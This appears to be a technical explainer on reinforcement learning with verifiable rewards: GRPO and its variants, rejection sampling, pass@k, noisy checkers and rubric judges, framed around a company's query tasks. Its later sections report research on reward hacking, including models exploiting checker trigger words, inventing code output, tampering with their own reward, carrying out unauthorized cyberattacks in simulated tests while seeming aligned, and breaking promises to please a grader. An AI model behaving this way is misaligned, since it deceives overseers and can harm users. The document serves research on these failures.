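*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a less resource-intensive version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Both methods need each response's advantage, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a measure of how good the response is relative to the average. PPO estimates the average with a second model, often as large as the policy, that the developer must also train. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average of their scores.

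For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of $G$ responses, $y_1$ to $y_G$, and the checker gives each a reward $r_i$. If $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, the advantage of a response is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Suppose the model writes eight queries to count the orders placed in March, and two of them return the correct count, 1,284. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct query has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$, so the eight advantages add up to zero.

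| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success gets a strong push upward, and a rare failure gets a strong push downward.

The update applies a response's advantage to every token in it. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. With $|y_i|$ for the number of tokens in the response, its contribution to the objective is

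$$C_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

GRPO maximizes the average of $C_i$ over the group and over prompts, minus a KL penalty if the developer wants one. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, take a token in a correct query that had a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. For a token in a wrong query, the gain stops once the probability has fallen to 8%. Clipping therefore limits how far one group can move the policy.

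It matters only when the developer makes several updates from the same responses, because every ratio equals 1 at the first update. The DeepSeekMath team and Chaudhry both made one update per set of responses.

Giving all tokens the same advantage is crude because if a query joins the right tables but filters the wrong month, GRPO lowers the probability of the correct join along with the mistake. DeepSeekMath also tried scoring each step of a solution with a separate model, which worked better than one score at the end. It sampled 64 responses to each question and scored them with a reward model trained on a checker's verdicts. Many later developers use the checker's score directly.

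### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO corrected

The formula divides each response's contribution by its length, $|y_i|$. Suppose one wrong query has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token in the long query gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the short one gets. Chaudhry credits Liu and colleagues (2025) with identifying this bias, which makes responses longer, especially wrong ones. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by response length. DAPO, another revision from 2025, divides by the total number of tokens across responses, so every token counts equally. Even with DAPO's version, Chaudhry's GRPO runs produced longer responses than the starting model.

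Some researchers, including Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, also leave out the division by the standard deviation. That division gives very hard and very easy prompts more influence. With it, the absolute values of the advantages in a group with one success out of eight sum to 66% of the total for an evenly split group, compared with 44% without it.

DAPO's other correction concerns groups from which GRPO learns nothing.

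### Measuring the success rate first

If the eight queries are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean (0 or 1, respectively), so every advantage is zero. The company has then paid for eight responses that do not change the policy. DAPO samples more prompts than it needs and drops those whose responses are all wrong or all right. This keeps each update useful but does not recover the cost of generating the discarded responses.

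If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate on the task | Chance of a mixed group, 8 responses | Chance of a mixed group, 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
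| 99% | 8% | 47% |

If the company's model solved each of the 1,000 tasks 1% of the time, one pass with groups of eight would produce 8,000 attempts but only about 77 useful groups. A larger group is more likely to be useful, but generating it takes proportionally more compute.

Before choosing RLVR, the company should measure its starting model's success rate on each task. An average of 25% could mean that the model always solves 250 tasks and never solves the other 750, in which case no group would contain both successes and failures. Sampling eight queries per task and counting the tasks with one to seven successes estimates how many groups will be useful at the start. A task with no successes may still be within reach, since a model with a 1% success rate fails all eight attempts 92% of the time. The company could take 64 samples for each of a smaller selection of those tasks.

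When a model almost never succeeds, it can be given some supervised training before reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) trained three small models on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Models that performed every separate skill reliably could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution. Training on a modest number of worked examples of the combination made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. The company could have an engineer write correct queries for some of the failing tasks and run SFT on those first.

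The share of useful groups also shrinks as the model improves. In one of Chaudhry's GRPO experiments, the share of groups with uniform results rose from 26 to 29% in the first 25 steps to 61 to 70% in the last 25. Developers can track this share to see when the prompts have become too easy.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler method that uses the same checker and runs SFT on the responses that pass. Chaudhry abbreviates it as RFT, but OpenAI uses that abbreviation for reinforcement fine-tuning.

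The method keeps the two correct queries about March orders and discards the other six. It gives every correct response the same weight, however rare, so a task the model solves in all eight attempts contributes eight training examples, while a task it solves once contributes one. The training set therefore consists mostly of responses to tasks the model can already solve reliably, unless the developer limits the number kept per task. GRPO would instead assign zero advantage to every response on the first task and a large advantage to the single success on the second.

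The basic method samples responses only once, from the starting model. A developer can also repeat the cycle with responses from the newly trained model. DeepSeekMath compares these versions on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Sampling from the current model throughout training beat sampling once, mostly in the later stages, when the model had changed more from the starting model. GRPO did better than both versions.

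### Chaudhry's controlled comparison

The DeepSeekMath comparison gave GRPO a learned reward and the other methods a plain check, so it did not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the reward. Chaudhry gave both methods the same checker and the same prompts, and registered predictions and a criterion for success before any training.

The tasks are artificial counting problems. One task is to take the integers from 3 to 51 that are even and divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and report the median, which is 652. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on these problems with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The three prompt sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed problems that the starting model solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

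On the easy and mixed sets, each method could use 19,200 responses. Rejection sampling drew 192 per prompt from the starting model before training, while GRPO drew eight at a time from the current policy over 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine settings for rejection sampling on each prompt set, to avoid comparing GRPO with a badly tuned method. For GRPO, Chaudhry tried one setting, taken from earlier work. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs, when the model always chose its most probable next token.

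| Prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Selected from mixed | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so rejection sampling barely changed this measure. But when the model sampled its answers at random, rejection sampling raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, and GRPO raised it to between 70% and 77%.

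Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The starting model scored 29.0% on these and rejection sampling scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, while GRPO reached 58.0% with the mixed prompts. The training data help explain the gap between the two methods, since hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses that rejection sampling kept.

Chaudhry had predicted that most of GRPO's lead came from ignoring prompts with uniform results, so giving rejection sampling only the 73 selected prompts would close most of the gap. Instead, rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower with the selected prompts than with the full mixed set. That drop is hardly larger than the 2.3 points by which scores could change when the same model ran on another machine, so selection probably neither helped nor hurt.

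Repeating rejection sampling for three rounds on the selected prompts, each with responses from the latest model, raised accuracy by 3.2 points. This closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap, though the repeated version also had more training steps and examples. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of failures, its comparisons within groups, its 300 refreshes or its higher learning rate. GRPO also had 19,200 responses on this set, against 14,016 for rejection sampling. The experiment cannot separate these causes, although the similar gaps on the other two sets suggest that the extra responses mattered little.

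Two further GRPO runs tested whether the gain required a meaningful reward. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and was 63.7% with a format reward, given for stating any final answer, right or wrong. The matching run with the correctness reward reached 78.7%. But the format reward raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%, a larger gain than one round of rejection sampling produced. It also brought accuracy on GSM8K, which was not part of the training, to 93.2%, about the same as the correctness reward did. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after RLVR may therefore come from the model finishing and stating its answer more reliably, though each control was run only once.

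Response length also complicates the comparison. Responses cut off at 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and GRPO's were cut off more often. Even if every cut-off response from rejection sampling had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, 20 to 55% of GRPO's responses were cut off, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results.

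The study's main limitation is its narrow scope. Chaudhry tested one model on one artificial task with at most 100 prompts, and did not try rejection sampling with a cap on easy examples or with fresh responses at every step. The study therefore shows only that GRPO beat the version of rejection sampling tested. The result is still relevant to the company, because a query task also has several steps and one exact result, and 1,000 tasks is a small dataset.

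### Studies that found the methods close

Chaudhry describes two studies from 2025 with a different result. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on correct responses was competitive with GRPO and PPO, and concluded that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding prompts whose responses are all wrong. Samineni and colleagues argued that, under common assumptions, GRPO is equivalent to repeated SFT on filtered responses. Their version of filtered SFT, which used failures as well as successes, performed about as well as GRPO.

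In both studies, the simpler method sampled from the current policy at every iteration. Xiong and colleagues also drew on about 860,000 problems, so their model was far less likely to overfit a few prompts. Chaudhry's basic version sampled once and trained for several passes on the same responses. The results are compatible if much of GRPO's lead comes from fresh responses and plentiful prompts. Chaudhry's partial recovery with three rounds supports this explanation.

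Training on failures alone may be useful. Chaudhry reports that Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing wrong responses, without rewarding right ones, often matched GRPO. The choice among full reinforcement learning algorithms seems to matter little. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six of them, including GRPO, PPO and DAPO, and the results differed only slightly.

A team with a working checker can reasonably start with rejection sampling, which needs only a sampling script and an SFT program. The team can then repeat the cycle once or twice and move to GRPO if performance on hard tasks stops improving. If the starting model is already close to its limit on easy tasks and fails on most others, Chaudhry's results support moving to GRPO sooner. Whether GRPO beats DPO on fresh responses is a separate comparison.

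### New abilities or more reliable ones

RLVR clearly makes models succeed more often. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems they could not solve before, and most of them measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. With a large $k$, pass@$k$ shows whether the model can solve a problem at all. A problem the model solves 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 99.4%.

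Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. On a competition exam, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. In a test on only two problems, the starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but can reduce the number of problems they can solve overall. By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning increased the number of problems solved at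 every $k$.

Chaudhry's GRPO models show a similar pattern. Given 64 attempts per problem, they solved 95.7 to 96.7% of 100 test problems, while the starting model solved 98.0%. However, 100 problems are too few to establish a decline.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for signs of new ability in a model's internal activations. They planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the activations of OLMo-2-1B at 13 points during RLVR. The classifiers did equally well throughout, so the model's internal representation of these mistakes had hardly changed. The training did have a clear effect at the point where the model states its final answer. This supports the view that RLVR mainly changes which answer comes out, but the evidence covers only one small model and one arithmetic task, and the earliest checkpoint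 already had 200 steps of training. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128, so this model showed no loss of coverage.

Wang and colleagues argue the opposite, using invented algebra systems that no model could have memorized. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight afterward, and the average success rate on those chains was about 60%.

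They explain this by multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% makes that $0.7^5$, or 17%. Becoming more reliable at single steps thus lets the model solve a problem it had almost never solved before.

Whether that counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues would call such an ability new, while Yue and colleagues would say the model already had it. Both groups agree that training strengthened something already there. Wang and colleagues also found that the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

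Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to solve some problems early in training that it had failed in all 256 earlier attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before. The researchers blame the losses on continued training on problems the model already solves. One success in eight attempts suggests a pass@256 of almost 100%, so further updates on that problem cannot add coverage, but they still concentrate probability on the few solutions the model already produces most often. Averaged over two benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

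Bayesian Boundary Gating gives problems less weight the more often the model solves them and drops those it solves frequently. Ordinary GRPO ignores groups in which every response is wrong, but this method penalizes those responses by giving failures a fixed reward of −1.

| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
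| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The gated version is slightly less accurate with one attempt but keeps or extends coverage. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 63.3% means three more problems solved. Still, the results suggest that the narrowing comes partly from how developers usually run RLVR.

Other work changes the training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs for training and tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs averaged 69.4% on the chains, compared with 40.3% after RLVR on the original problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model learned to combine given numbers into a target and then handled larger sets of numbers and unfamiliar forms of solution. Both results show that skills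 carry over to new combinations. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families by adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit. The teacher supplied some of the new solutions, which fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that learning from a stronger model extends coverage.

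Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer because the outcome depends on what the starting model can already do. The evidence fits that view. Ordinary RLVR mostly improves reliability, but it can help a model solve previously unsolved problems when the model has the component skills and sometimes succeeds during training. None of the models named here has more than 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result.

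For the company, reliability is probably enough. A customer who asks for a report gets one query, and the company has no known result to help it pick the best of 256 attempts. Coverage matters more for a system that can test many attempts, such as a coding agent with a test suite. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the starting model solved but the trained model no longer solves, because a higher pass@1 can hide these losses. The company can count them on held-out query tasks and stop training when losses begin to outnumber gains.

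## Incomplete checkers and scoring rubrics

A checker can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). The company's checker produces a false negative if it compares results as text and a correct query returns "1,284" instead of "1284". It produces a false positive if a query counts orders shipped in March instead of orders placed in March, and the two counts happen to be equal in the test database.

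### How many rewarded answers are wrong

Suppose the model writes 1,000 queries and 10% of them are right. All 100 right queries pass, and so do 5% of the 900 wrong ones, or 45. The checker has then rewarded 145 queries, of which 45, or 31%, are wrong. In general, let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The wrong share of the rewarded answers is

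$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + (1-m)\,p}$$

A checker with fixed error rates is less reliable on harder tasks. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, wrong answers make up 5% of those it accepts when half of all answers are right, but 83% when only 1% are. On a task the model cannot solve, every rewarded answer is wrong. If one such answer in a group of eight passes, GRPO gives it a large advantage of +2.65.

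The effect on training depends on whether the checker's errors repeat. If they are random, any wrong query has a 5% chance of passing each time, so its average reward is 0.05, while a right query always earns 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the shared objective then gives right queries over 99.9% of the probability. If the same 5% of wrong queries pass every time, they earn as much as right queries, so the best policy multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. Accuracy then rises from 10% to only 69%, although nearly every query passes.

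Training can also push the share of rewarded answers that are wrong above 31%. If the wrong queries that pass rely on a trick that works on many tasks, learning it on one task makes the policy more likely to use it on others, and $f$ rises. If the policy improves to 20% right answers but half of its wrong answers now pass, 67% of the rewarded answers are wrong.

### Measured error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that whether a checker more often rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that match mathematical answers mostly reject right ones. In one study the survey cites, such a program had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on a standard mathematics test, while a language model doing the same job had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.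 Error rates also depend on a checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of right answers that had been rewritten in a mathematically identical form.

Unit tests tend to accept incorrect code. In one audit, an automated search found fixes that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Even the proof checker Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a mistranslation of the original problem.

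Many checks are one-sided, meaning that a failure proves an answer wrong but a pass does not prove it right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this for Qwen3-4B before any training. They compared partial checks with full verification:

| Problems | Partial check | Wrong answers caught | Passing answers that were wrong |
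|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and basic constraints | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors in its own answer | 12.5% | 46.3% |

Every answer that failed a test or a constraint was wrong, and so were 95.8% of the answers the model rejected when checking its own work. The public tests for TACO and CodeContests catch nearly the same share of wrong programs, yet passing programs are wrong three times as often on TACO. The formula above explains the difference, because the figures imply that only about 6% of all TACO programs were right, compared with 25% on CodeContests.

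### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and corrupted some of the test results. With a chosen probability, they swapped passes and failures for every response in a group. Corrupting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point from 89.0, the score without corruption. The loss was 2.0 points at 30%, and performance dropped sharply at 40%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one.

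Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, the other 90% still push the policy in the right direction, and the average update is 80% as large as without noise. At 50%, the correct and reversed updates cancel on average. Corrupting the rewards of individual responses does more damage because it changes which responses in a group look better. At a 10% rate, it lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, while reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 89.1.

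*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general rule for random errors, using $J = 1 - f - m$. The policy improves if $J$ is above zero, does not change at zero and gets worse below it. The checker in the worked example has $J = 0.95$, so the theory predicts success. But a positive $J$ does not guarantee improvement for every model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on 30% of questions, where $J$ is still 0.4.

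The errors in these experiments followed no pattern that the policy could learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) instead added specific faults to an exact checker for sums of long decimal numbers. With the exact checker, training raised accuracy from about 20% to nearly 90%.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers written in English | Progress is slower, but the model learns to avoid the fault |
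| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

False negatives mostly delayed learning. Qwen got around the rule against English by answering in Chinese, and OLMo did so by adding repetitive words that confused the language detector. False positives did lasting harm. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Nearly all rewards in a group were then equal, so GRPO had little left to learn from.

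The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A response that opened with "Certainly" usually did the sum properly. With "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depends mainly on how often the starting model shows the rewarded habit and whether that habit goes with right answers. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the result well. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false positives at the start but a worse model at the end, apparently because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

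Real test suites can be less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks. One version was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using roughly a hundred generated tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions finished only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. Of the rewarded programs that failed the larger suite, about 48% were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults in the tests.

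The share of false positives in that experiment did not grow over 400 steps. The wrong programs looked like real attempts at the task, and the model already made the same kinds of errors before training. The programs shared no trick, such as a trigger word, which is probably why training did not amplify them. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

### Learning only from failures

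If only failures are trustworthy, a method can learn from them alone. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), introduced by Xu and colleagues in November 2026, never directly rewards a passing response. For each failing response it minimizes

$$w \cdot \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta\, g_\theta(y)}\big)$$

where $g_\theta(y)$ is the gain over the reference model, as in DPO, and $w$ is the share of the group that passed. If two of eight queries pass, NOPO lowers the probability of the six failures with a weight of 0.25 and leaves the two passing queries alone. The push weakens as a failure becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has lost 20 nats gets about a quarter of the initial push.

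Lowering a failed response's probability does not determine which other responses gain probability. The weight $w$ addresses this weakness. When some responses in the group pass, the freed probability is more likely to go to useful responses. When all of them fail, $w$ is zero and NOPO skips the group.

Averaged over the five sets of problems, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. The picture changes with the number of attempts, as the CodeContests results show:

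| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO did far better with a single attempt, even though a fifth of the passing programs had been wrong at the start. NOPO solved many more problems when given more attempts, but the company sends each customer only one query, so these results favor GRPO with a better checker. NOPO also needs a checker that catches many failures. In the main comparison, it lost to GRPO only on OlympiadBench with Qwen3-8B, where the checker caught only 8.8% of wrong answers. Xu and colleagues tested only two models, both Qwen.

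### Reward hacking of checkers

A policy can hack a checker by guessing, producing the expected outputs without solving the problem, satisfying a loose matching rule, or changing the tests if it has access to them. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever passes.

Hacking can also come from earlier training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which SFT on a stronger model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained a hack, produced six models. Two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning carries a similar risk, because every wrong answer that passes the checker goes into the SFT data.

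Reward hacking may spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward to satisfy a grader. The starting model never carried out such attacks. When there was no clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned, so ordinary behavioral tests would have missed the problem. The researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment shows what heavy reward hacking can lead to but doesn't measure how often normal training produces the same behavior.

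Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models change their behavior to match what they believe their grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another copy on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise. A late version from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training broke the promise in 87% of cases after training on the first set of documents and in 9% after training on the second. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

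Reward hacking appears to strengthen this tendency. In a separate test on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the ordinary model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to hack rewards shifted by 86. Training with a faulty checker may therefore teach a model to look for what the grader accepts, in addition to the trick that passes the checker.

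### Rubrics for partly checkable tasks

A program can test whether a reply about the forecasting module names a menu that exists, but not whether the explanation is clear and complete. For such tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. A judge model, which is a language model instructed to grade, marks each criterion as met or not. Because the criteria are specific to the prompt, they can include facts that a judge model given only general principles might lack.

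Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually with a reference answer in view. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the judge's mark $s_k$ is 1 or 0. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

GRPO can use this number in place of a checker's 1 or 0. The table shows their weights applied to an invented rubric for the question "How do I connect the forecasting module to my sales data?"

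| Criterion | Weight | Brief, correct reply | Long reply with an invented feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: names the right menu | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Important: states which permission is needed | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Optional: links to the setup guide | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Pitfall: mentions no feature the product lacks | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

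The reply with the invented feature wins, although a customer who follows it may waste an hour. The company could raise the weight of the pitfall or set the reward to zero whenever a reply invents a feature. Or the judge can read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This method needs no numerical weights and worked best overall for Gunjal and colleagues, but the company can't see how each criterion affected the score.

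They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts in several ways and compared the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
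| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Having a good reference answer mattered more than having people write the criteria. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of generic criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main HealthBench tests, so a model that had learned what that judge scores highly would also have done well on the tests. On multiple-choice science questions, which are harder to game, the relative advantage of rubrics over a judge without one was up to 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

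### How judges and rubrics fail

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked the training judge's marks against a panel of three stronger models. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had false-positive rates of 10.3% on medical criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this judge and, every 25 steps, examined the criteria the judge newly marked as satisfied. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new marks on medical criteria at first and 65% by the end. On scientific criteria, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

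With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel rejected only 15 to 28% of new credits, and the share did not rise. Both judges made much the same mistakes, though the weaker one made them about seven times as often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, counted points that the response only implied, and accepted statements that were on the right topic but didn't make the exact claim. If a single criterion in the company's rubric asked for "the menu and the permission", a reply with only the menu might pass.

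Judges can also approve responses with no content. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Llama-3-70B accepted lone symbols and generic opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to return empty answers that the judge accepted.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias, for example by making answers longer or more flattering. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores is a sign of hacking, while a constant gap may only mean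 that one judge is more lenient.

A better judge does not make up for an incomplete rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge on medical prompts, the panel preferred the new model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. They think this imbalance encouraged longer answers with more claims, including more false ones, but they did not test a more balanced rubric and ran each configuration only once.

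Two recent proposals try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric changes during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. The two methods can be combined.

### Rubrics compared with preference pairs

For its new product line, the company could write rubrics or have annotators compare pairs of replies. An annotator who compares two replies can react to anything in them, including a tone or a misleading sentence that nobody thought to list. A rubric covers only what its author wrote down, but the company can read it, update it when the product changes and use it on new replies without training a reward model. If the comparisons reflect a mistaken preference, the company may need to collect new labels to correct it.

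The evidence doesn't settle whether rubrics or collected pairs work better. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with SFT and other judge scores, but not with training on collected pairs. Gupta and Joshi cite one relevant result, where a judge using checklists was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. Rubrics seem better when experts can state what a good answer must contain, as with setup instructions. Pairs suit qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as tone. A company that trains on rubrics should still collect some comparisons made without them, because Mahmoud and colleagues found a decline that only a judgment of the whole answer revealed.

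### Tests before training

The company can find many of these faults with samples from its starting model.

1. Have an engineer write several correct queries for each of 50 tasks, using different methods and output formats. Any that fail are false negatives.
2. Ask a person to read 200 passing queries without relying on the checker's result. If 31% are wrong, a sample of this size gives a margin of error of about 6 points. Report easy and hard tasks separately, because the wrong share is likely to be higher on hard ones.
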